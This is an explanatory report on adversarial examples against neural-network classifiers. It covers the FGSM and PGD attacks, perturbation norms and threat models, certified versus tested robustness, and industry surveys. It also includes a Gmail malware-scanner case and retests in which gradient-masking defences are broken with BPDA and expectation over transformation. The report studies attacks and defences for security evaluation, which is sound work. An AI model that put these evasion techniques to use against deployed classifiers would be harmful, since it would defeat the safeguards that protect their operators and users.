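# Defences against adversarial examples in neural networks: common practice compared with research-grade and certified methods

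## Adversarial examples and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err. In the usual illustration, a neural network correctly labels what a photograph shows. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network gives the new picture a different label, often with high confidence. Attackers have also fooled models that process sound recordings, filter spam or detect malicious software.

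Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature on adversarial robustness at more than 3,000 papers in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences. They complained that it is often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only make the usual attacks work badly. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the attacks work and of the conditions under which a published robustness percentage was measured.

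### Where the discovery came from

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on adversarial examples to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen word changes would get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so the spammer misspells the words that count most towards spam and adds some that are typical of honest mail.

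Many people hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to evade than linear ones. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files using a non-linear support vector machine, a type of classifier widely used before deep learning. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed this low rate to the non-linearity. Biggio and Roli point out that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple to evade this one.

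The better attack came the same year, in a paper that Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, used the classifier's gradient, which is a list of how fast the output changes as each input changes. The attack used the gradient to choose changes that made a malicious file look less suspicious to the classifier, and repeated this until the file was classified as legitimate. It could only add keywords to a PDF, since removing them tends to corrupt the file, but five to ten additions were almost always enough against a linear support vector machine. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the real classifier had labelled.

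Neural networks seemed much tougher in this experiment because their output was almost flat around most malicious files. The slopes were close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding a second term that pulled each file towards typical legitimate ones kept the attack going, and it found adversarial examples that the first version had missed.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while studying what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of their choosing. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, although according to Biggio and Roli the group had expected the background or the object itself to change visibly. The group made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich", and coined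 the term "adversarial examples".

In their tests on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left 51% classified correctly. A second network of a different size misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to defeat the first network, but made no errors on digits with somewhat larger random noise. An attack computed on one model and used against another is now called a transfer attack.

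### Why small changes are enough

Szegedy's group had no settled explanation for adversarial examples, and others suspected that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks caused them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that even a plain linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which gives a model 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "cat", and one below zero means "dog". Each weight is either 0.02 or -0.02. The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range.

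To push the total down, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then pull in the same direction:

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

A picture with a total of +1, which the usual logistic formula turns into a 73% probability of "cat", ends up at −0.93, or 28%. Now let a coin decide the sign of each change. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

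√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035

The chosen change shifts the score about 55 times as much as the random one, though it moves no pixel further. In general, with n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit of ε per input, the attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows as images get bigger, even if the limit per pixel stays the same. A model's behaviour under random noise is therefore poor evidence about its behaviour under attack.

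Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. This limit is generous, but people can still read such digits easily. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because those are easier to train, and an attack derived by treating them as linear also worked. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the best-known demonstration, changing each colour value by about one brightness step changed the label that GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda.

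Researchers have not settled whether linearity fully explains adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews other explanations. One is that networks behave well near realistic images and become brittle only away from them, but this cannot be the full explanation because researchers have also found adversarial examples among realistic images. The paper itself proposes that adversarial examples arise because the set of inputs a network assigns to one concept has very high dimensionality. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) instead suggest that networks are vulnerable because they pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. In small artificial networks, this packing was enough to create the vulnerability,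 and models with similar training data developed similar overlaps, which would explain transfer. These explanations are all consistent with the sum above, but they differ on why the slopes of a trained network give an attacker so much to add up.

### One step, then many

For a deep network the slopes take the place of the weights. Training a network means lowering its loss, a number L(x, y) that grows as the output for input x moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to drive the loss up. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

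x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each input, and "sign" reduces each slope to +1 or −1. Every input moves by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the loss. No other change within the limit does more harm to a linear classifier like the one above, but for a deep network the step is only a good guess, because the slopes change as the inputs move.

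The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the slopes after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does exactly that, and it became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training method on it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and implementations also keep it within the limits of a valid image. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. One such step, for three colour values with invented slopes, goes like this:

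| Original value | Before the step | Slope of the loss | After moving by 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.004 | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 61 | −0.0003 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.01 | −1 | 0 |

The value that began at 120 can go no higher than 128, so the projection reduces it from 129 to 128. The value that began at 64 stays within its limits and moves the full step. The last value would fall below 0, which is black, so it is set to 0. The size of the slope doesn't affect the size of the step, so a slope of 0.0003 moves a value as far as a slope of 0.01.

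Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses hardly differed. From these results they conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Measuring the change

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on how the change is measured, and two measures, or norms, dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

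ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets limit an attacker in different ways. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every colour value, but each by at most 8/255 of its range. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it on one, moving that value by up to half its range. RobustBench uses these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs.

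Croce and colleagues took the budgets from earlier work, which set them so that a picture's true label should not change. These budgets are conventions, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the benchmark's attacks at 8/255 alter the test images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. A more basic objection is that real attackers do not keep to norm bounds at all. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede this but defend the norms as a minimum, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although withstanding such changes does not guarantee that it will withstand those attackers.

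Readers often need to compare a result in one norm with a result in the other. For a change δ to n inputs, the rule is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The ℓ2 distance reaches the right-hand limit when every input changes by the full ε. The sum of squares is then nε², and its square root is ε√n. The ℓ∞ budget defines a cube centred on the image, and ε√n is the distance from the image to a corner. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that distance is 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, a guarantee for all changes up to 0.5 in ℓ2 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 2.3/255.

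The gap widens as images get larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 guarantee of radius 1 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.66/255. This is less than one brightness step, so an attacker who shifts every colour value by a single step leaves the guaranteed region. To cover the ImageNet budget of 4/255, the ℓ2 radius would have to be about 6.1.

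### What the attacker knows and wants

Norm and budget are one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues insist on stating a threat model because without one, either no experiment could refute a claim of robustness or any experiment could. Some attackers are content with any wrong label, while others need a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants malicious files to be classified as harmless and has no use for harmless files being classified as malicious.

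A white-box attacker knows the model and its defence completely, including the weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge lies between these two, but definitions vary. From here on, the term means an attacker who knows the model but not the defence, which is the useful meaning for a defence that engineers place in front of an existing model. Biggio and Roli use it for an attacker who typically knows the kind of classifier but not its training data or weights. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameter values. Readers need to check which meaning applies when a defence is described as "robust in the grey-box setting".

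Research papers mostly assume a white-box attacker, which can seem unfair to a company that keeps its model private. Carlini and colleagues justify the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. Under this rule, a designer assumes that the enemy knows how the system works and keeps secret only something small and easy to replace, such as a key. A defence may therefore rely on fresh random numbers for every input, but not on a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can work out the vector from the outputs and subtract it. The white-box assumption also leads to stronger claims, since robustness against someone who knows everything implies robustness against someone who knows less, but not the reverse. An attacker's knowledge matters only if the attacker uses it, so serious evaluations include adaptive attacks, which are designed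 against the particular defence.

### Tested figures and proved figures

Researchers want to know the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets, the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore bound this share from above and below.

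One way to test a robustness claim is to attack the network. If an attack changes the network's label for an image, the network is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, a better one may still succeed. The share of images still classified correctly under attack, which researchers report as robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and it can only fall as attacks improve. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

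Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, later tested 49 published models independently with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them. The Mądry model, whose published figure was by then 47.04%, fell to 44.04%. That three-point drop is small for this group of models, which gives some support to the conjecture about PGD.

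A robustness claim can also rest on proof. For some networks, a program can compute a certificate, which is a radius around an input within which the network's label cannot change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under any attack within that budget. When the program cannot certify an image, an adversarial example may exist, or the proof method may be too weak to rule one out.

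Suppose a network gets 850 of 1,000 test images right. Attacks break 350 of these, and a prover certifies 300 of the remaining 500. The tested robust accuracy is 50%, the certified accuracy is 30%, and the true robust accuracy lies between them. The linear model with 3,072 inputs is a rare case where the two bounds meet. A picture with a total of +1 keeps its label under any change smaller than 4.15/255 per input, and a well-chosen change just above that size alters the label. For deep networks the gap can be wide, so a certified accuracy of 30% is no evidence that a defence is weaker than one with a tested accuracy of 50%.

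Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, not a correct one. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the certified region. Carlini and colleagues add that the proofs cover only particular images, usually those in a test set, and don't establish whether the network will be robust on a new image.

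### The five parts of a claim

A complete robustness claim specifies the data, the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge, and whether the figure comes from tests or proof. Four models by Logan Engstrom and colleagues show how much the figure depends on the first three. Croce and Hein tested all four using AutoAttack, with full access to each model.

| Data | Norm | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
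|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3 | 55.3% | 28.3% |

The 69% and 49% models were tested on the same photographs but against different attackers, so the last column alone doesn't show that the 69% model is the best defence. Any comparison should also include clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model gets right, because a defence that greatly reduces it may not be worth having where attacks are rare.

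### Practical and research-grade

In this report, a practical defence is one that an engineer can add to a system with available tools. These defences are input transformations, purifiers that try to remove the perturbation, detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. A research-grade defence is one that has withstood adaptive attacks by people who knew how it worked, or that comes with a certificate.

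The first word describes ease of use and the second describes evidence, so both can apply to the same defence, as they do to adversarial training. Engineers can apply it to their own models with published code, and Croce and colleagues report that two early adversarially trained models, including Mądry's, have withstood many thorough evaluations. It provides no certificate, so its robustness is known only from testing. Most other defences without a certificate have fared worse. According to Brau and colleagues, someone usually proposes a defence and shows that it stops the known attacks, and then a stronger or just better-tuned attack weakens it.

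## What organisations do about adversarial examples

Few organisations that use machine learning have any of these defences in place. The figures all support this, but they are rough because they come from interviews and questionnaires with small samples, some of them weighted towards people who already work in security.

### What practitioners have in place

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Most of the organisations were large, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where one would expect defences. Only three said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction counts 25 of the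 28 as lacking the right tools, probably because it adds the three government bodies to the 22 that said no. Five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. One analyst, more concerned about phishing and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the standard libraries for building neural networks, came with protection against such attacks, but neither does. A network trained in the ordinary way with either library is about as easy to fool as the networks in the early experiments.

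The number of organisations with a defence depends partly on what counts as one. In 13 of the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), people mentioned ordinary security measures such as passwords and encryption; in the other two, they mentioned no defence. In eight interviews, people mentioned a measure specific to machine learning, but often as a routine part of the system, without connecting it with security. Nine of the 15 participants believed that techniques they already used would work as defences.

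Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 said that someone had got round one of their AI systems. Only three of the 24 described inputs that had misled a model. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, two described poisoning, and nine were too vague to classify. Two of the three cases of misleading inputs involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third, in which job applicants spammed a recruitment system, was the only fairly clear case of deliberate evasion in the survey, and it apparently didn't require gradients.

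The questionnaire covered broad measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans, human review and security testing, so it did not measure how many organisations used specific defences such as adversarial training. Organisations had more of these broad measures if they had already suffered an incident, expected one, or were further along in putting models into production. Their size made no significant difference.

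Practitioners who dismissed adversarial examples mostly said that an attacker could not access the model's inputs (11 answers), that their use of the model ruled the attack out (10), or that nobody would bother (7). Four said they already had a defence. Grosse and colleagues quote one of these, which consists of access controls, logging, monitoring and encryption. These measures keep intruders out but do little to stop an authorised customer from uploading an altered image.

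### Why they hold back

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) examined the reasons in more depth in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing platform Upwork, leaving security out of the job advertisement to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. Only one tested models for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored them for attacks.

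Projects lacked the time and resources for defences. One participant estimated that a proper defence would take three or four experts and millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because it would lose money. It was also unclear who was responsible for protecting the model. Machine-learning staff tended to think it was the security team's job, but several had little or no contact with that team.

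Other obstacles were misunderstandings. One participant thought that only an intruder on the company's own servcould attack its models with adversarial examples, but the company let customers query the models over the internet, which is enough access for a black-box attack. Another participant promised colleagues a treat if they could find any input that broke a new model. This can turn up strange formats and extreme values, but, like testing with random noise, it is poor evidence of whether the model can resist attacks.

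*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and provides the least evidence. Its industry half is an online survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, so it is weak evidence about practice in 2026. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, a category that included privacy problems. About two-thirds thought that security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy, a worry that Mink's participants also raised. Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, but a background in machine learning, which the people who build models usually have, made no significant difference.

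The academic half involved 15 students, most of them studying information security, who tried two exercises in which players attack a practice system. Nearly all had done exercises of this kind before, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from them. The new exercises left more students convinced that machine learning and security are connected, but they taught poisoning attacks rather than adversarial examples.

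### What an engineer finds on looking for a defence

Mink's participants said they would look for a ready-made package, ideally inside a library they already used, but none knew of one. Packages do exist. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues had already listed three for testing models: CleverHans, SecML and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART also supplies defences, including preprocessors (which alter each input), adversarial training, detectors and certified classifiers.

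Such a menu lists input transformations next to adversarial training, although the two have very different records under attack. The research literature can also mislead an engineer who reads only one paper. Kakkad and colleagues say that adversarial training, detectors and feature squeezing (simplifying inputs) have been proven effective. Mink and colleagues instead warn that defences without a guarantee do not hold up against an adaptive attacker, and that certified defences often reduce accuracy, add complexity or need larger models.

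Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents an open-source toolkit with more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules. Talluri, an independent researcher, warns that one of the field's riskiest assumptions is that a fixed set of attacks can represent safety. In an experiment that supports this warning, Talluri attacked ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms as well as the usual ℓ∞. Under each model's worst norm, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ figure. (The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives that gap as 11.2 points.) An engineer who picks a model by its leaderboard rank therefore gets protection against one kind of change.

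The toolkit also has a quick screening step for gradient masking, in which a defence hides the slopes that an attack follows but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Talluri reports that the screen catches 92% of cases, but chose the main threshold to reach that rate on 12 known examples, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones. The main signal is a large average slope, so a network whose slopes are almost zero, like the one that stalled the first gradient attack on PDF detectors, would not trigger it. A defence that passes the screen still has to survive an adaptive attack.

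NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that engineers can use for guidance. Talluri calls the 2025 edition authoritative. The taxonomy helps organisations name their risks, but they still have to test the defences they pick. Legal pressure to do this is growing slowly. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust against adversarial examples. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

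### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Organisations without these defences may have their priorities right. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that real attackers of machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given these defences low priority. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients.

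The surveys contain examples of the simple tactics. One participant in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* described common criminals who exploited gaps in an AI system for semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that the research field existed. A respondent to the 2022 questionnaire had watched users try different comments to learn what set off a spam filter, then share the results. If such tactics work, an attacker has no reason to train a substitute model.

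The argument is especially strong for systems that monitor network traffic for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a model, and that these systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The inputs also constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely, as they could with the pixels of an image. The paper concludes that, for these systems, most defences against gradient attacks bring too little benefit to justify their drawbacks.

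*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) takes a similar view of attacks that other writers have presented as real. Most of its cases come from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some of the attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In other cases, academics had attacked a system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. For each case, the paper looks for the cheapest way to reduce the risk, which need not involve a more robust model. On this view, an organisation should first restrict access, monitor use and have people review important decisions.

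For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders have. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack in only 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%, but many black-box attacks need hundreds of queries. The table compares the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that 11 published attacks needed.

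| Queries | Practitioners allowing this many | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in the range that practitioners allowed least often, among the ranges below 100,000. But about 24% of practitioners (the sum of the last three rows with a number) allowed more than 1,000 queries, which is enough for at least ten of the 11 attacks. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume too much access and that organisations need mitigations. They add that a security assessment should not rely on a query limit, because anyone who runs the system can change it.

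The survey may also understate the danger from transfer attacks, which an attacker can prepare without querying the target. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, training it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can develop adversarial examples on it, because it is similar to the private one.

Hardly anyone looks for attacks on their models, so the claim that nobody has seen a real attacker compute gradients is weaker than it sounds. None of Mink's participants monitored their models for attacks, and most of the security engineers in the 2020 interviews had no means of detecting one. Mink and colleagues also cite criminals who got past the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group and impersonated its customers. This shows that fooling a model can be profitable, though not that the criminals used gradients.

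Attacks are also getting easier to mount. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and others in which AI agents tried to break published defences. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of defences in real research code, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what an attacker could now automate.

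### A defence in Gmail

The best-documented deployment among these sources is in Gmail's malware scanning. Scanning every attachment with every detector would be too slow, so Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to recognise the type of a file and send it to the right specialised scanner. Magika's developers had said they did not build it to withstand attacks. Gmail adopted it anyway because it recognised many important file types better than the older tools.

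Google had published Magika's weights and used the same ones in Gmail, so any outsider could mount a white-box attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely from Google, showed that changing 13 bytes made Magika misjudge 90% of the files without breaking them. In a test between the researchers' own accounts, a malicious PDF got through Gmail's whole scanning system.

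Nasr and colleagues accept most of the argument about real attackers. They agree that using gradients is rarely the easiest way to attack a system, but found it easier in this case than the usual method of disguising malware from a specialised scanner. They aimed only to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. Google changed the model even though the attack might not count as a real-world threat by the standard of *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, since nobody carried it out with malice.

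Keeping the weights secret was a weak defence by itself. The team retrained Magika from a different random starting point and tested whether attacks computed on one version fooled another. Attacks limited to ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the weights. An attacker could make up much of the difference by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fooled them all. Other standard defences based on randomness did not help much either.

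The team then developed its own defence, which Google deployed. Against the new model, even an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the team designed and tested its defences against transfer attacks, in which the attacker knows how Google trains the model but does not have its weights. The figure does not measure how well the defence would work if the weights leaked.

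## Nine defences of 2018 retested

The figures for Gmail's new model come from the team that designed it. In most research papers, too, the people who propose a defence choose the attacks that test it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined whether outside testing would confirm such figures. From the papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they retested all nine defences that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof.

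Seven of the nine appeared robust only because of gradient masking, which hides the slopes that attacks follow. The retest defeated six of these completely or almost completely, with two keeping 5% and 9% accuracy. It defeated the seventh only partly, as that defence still classified 55% of images correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) nevertheless describes all seven as circumvented. The other two defences were versions of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them.

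The seven defences work in different ways. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Another defence transforms the input, for example by JPEG compression or by rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. Stochastic activation pruning switches off parts of the network at random, and another method randomly resizes and pads the picture. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model trained on ordinary pictures to replace the input with a similar but more typical one. The last, local intrinsic dimensionality, detects adversarial examples by their distances to neighbouring inputs. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence, so counting it among the failures is a little unfair.

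The table compares claimed and retested accuracy. The claims for activation pruning and the Mądry model come from robust-ml, a public list of defences, and the other claims come from the retest paper.

| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Claimed | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80% | 30% |
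| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Mądry model (adversarial training) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective, since the Mądry model kept 47% accuracy under attack without it. The designers had trained their network on examples from their own fairly weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

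### How a defence hides its gradients

PGD uses gradients to determine which way to move each pixel, and Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence can make those gradients unreliable. Gradients are shattered when a step of the computation has no useful slope, as with rounding, JPEG compression or thermometer encoding. They are random when the defence is random, and so differ from one run to the next. They explode or vanish when the defence passes the picture through a long series of computations, because the slopes of all the steps are multiplied together. If each of fifty steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

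Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the defence unchanged, but when computing gradients they replace the step that shatters them with a smooth approximation.

Suppose a model takes a single input x between 0 and 1, and a defence rounds x to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. The model multiplies the rounded value by 4 and subtracts 2.3 to get a score, and a positive score means "cat". At x = 0.62, the rounded value is 0.6 and the score is +0.1. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its slope here is 0. The slope of the whole system is therefore 4 × 0 = 0, and PGD leaves x unchanged.

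A rounded value is always close to the original, so "leave x alone" is a good stand-in for rounding, and its slope is 1. The attacker now gets a slope of 4 × 1 = 4, which means that lowering x lowers the score. With steps of 0.03 and a budget of 0.1, the attack runs as follows:

| Step | x | Rounded value | Actual score | Score if nothing were rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.18 |
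| 1 | 0.59 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.18 |

Nothing seems to happen for two steps, and the label changes on the third. The attacker keeps the real rounding when computing the score because, as the last column shows, someone who removed it altogether would stop at step 2, believing that the attack had worked, while the defended model still answered "cat". Athalye and colleagues found the same problem with real defences, where using the stand-in throughout failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

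For random defences the remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which averages the slopes over many runs. If four runs give one pixel slopes of +0.4, −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, an attacker who looks at only one of them may move the pixel the wrong way. The average is +0.1, so raising the pixel raises the loss on average. In symbols, with t for the defence's random transformation and E for the average over its possible values,

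∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓL(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(tᵢ(x), y)

Ten runs per attack step were enough to defeat activation pruning. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding, had dismissed an attack on many more of the possible patterns as "computationally impossible", but the attacker only needs a sample of them. Athalye and colleagues reduced this defence's accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs. Some of the input transformations were both random and non-differentiable, and combining EOT with BPDA defeated them.

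BPDA also works against defences that use long chains of computation. PixelDefend's output resembles its input, so the attacker can again substitute "leave x alone" and avoid computing slopes through the generative model. Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. Athalye and colleagues first searched among the pictures its generative model can produce, a change of variables that avoids the chain, and found adversarial examples there. A perfect purifier would leave these pictures untouched because they already look typical, so the principle behind the defence gives no protection. The real purifier is imperfect and altered them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, and the 55% of attempts that failed are therefore poor evidence for the principle.

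### Thirteen more in 2020

Testing has changed since 2018, but newer defences have still failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The group then attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and broke all of them. They chose the thirteen to cover a range of ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they made the selection before attacking and reported every case. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

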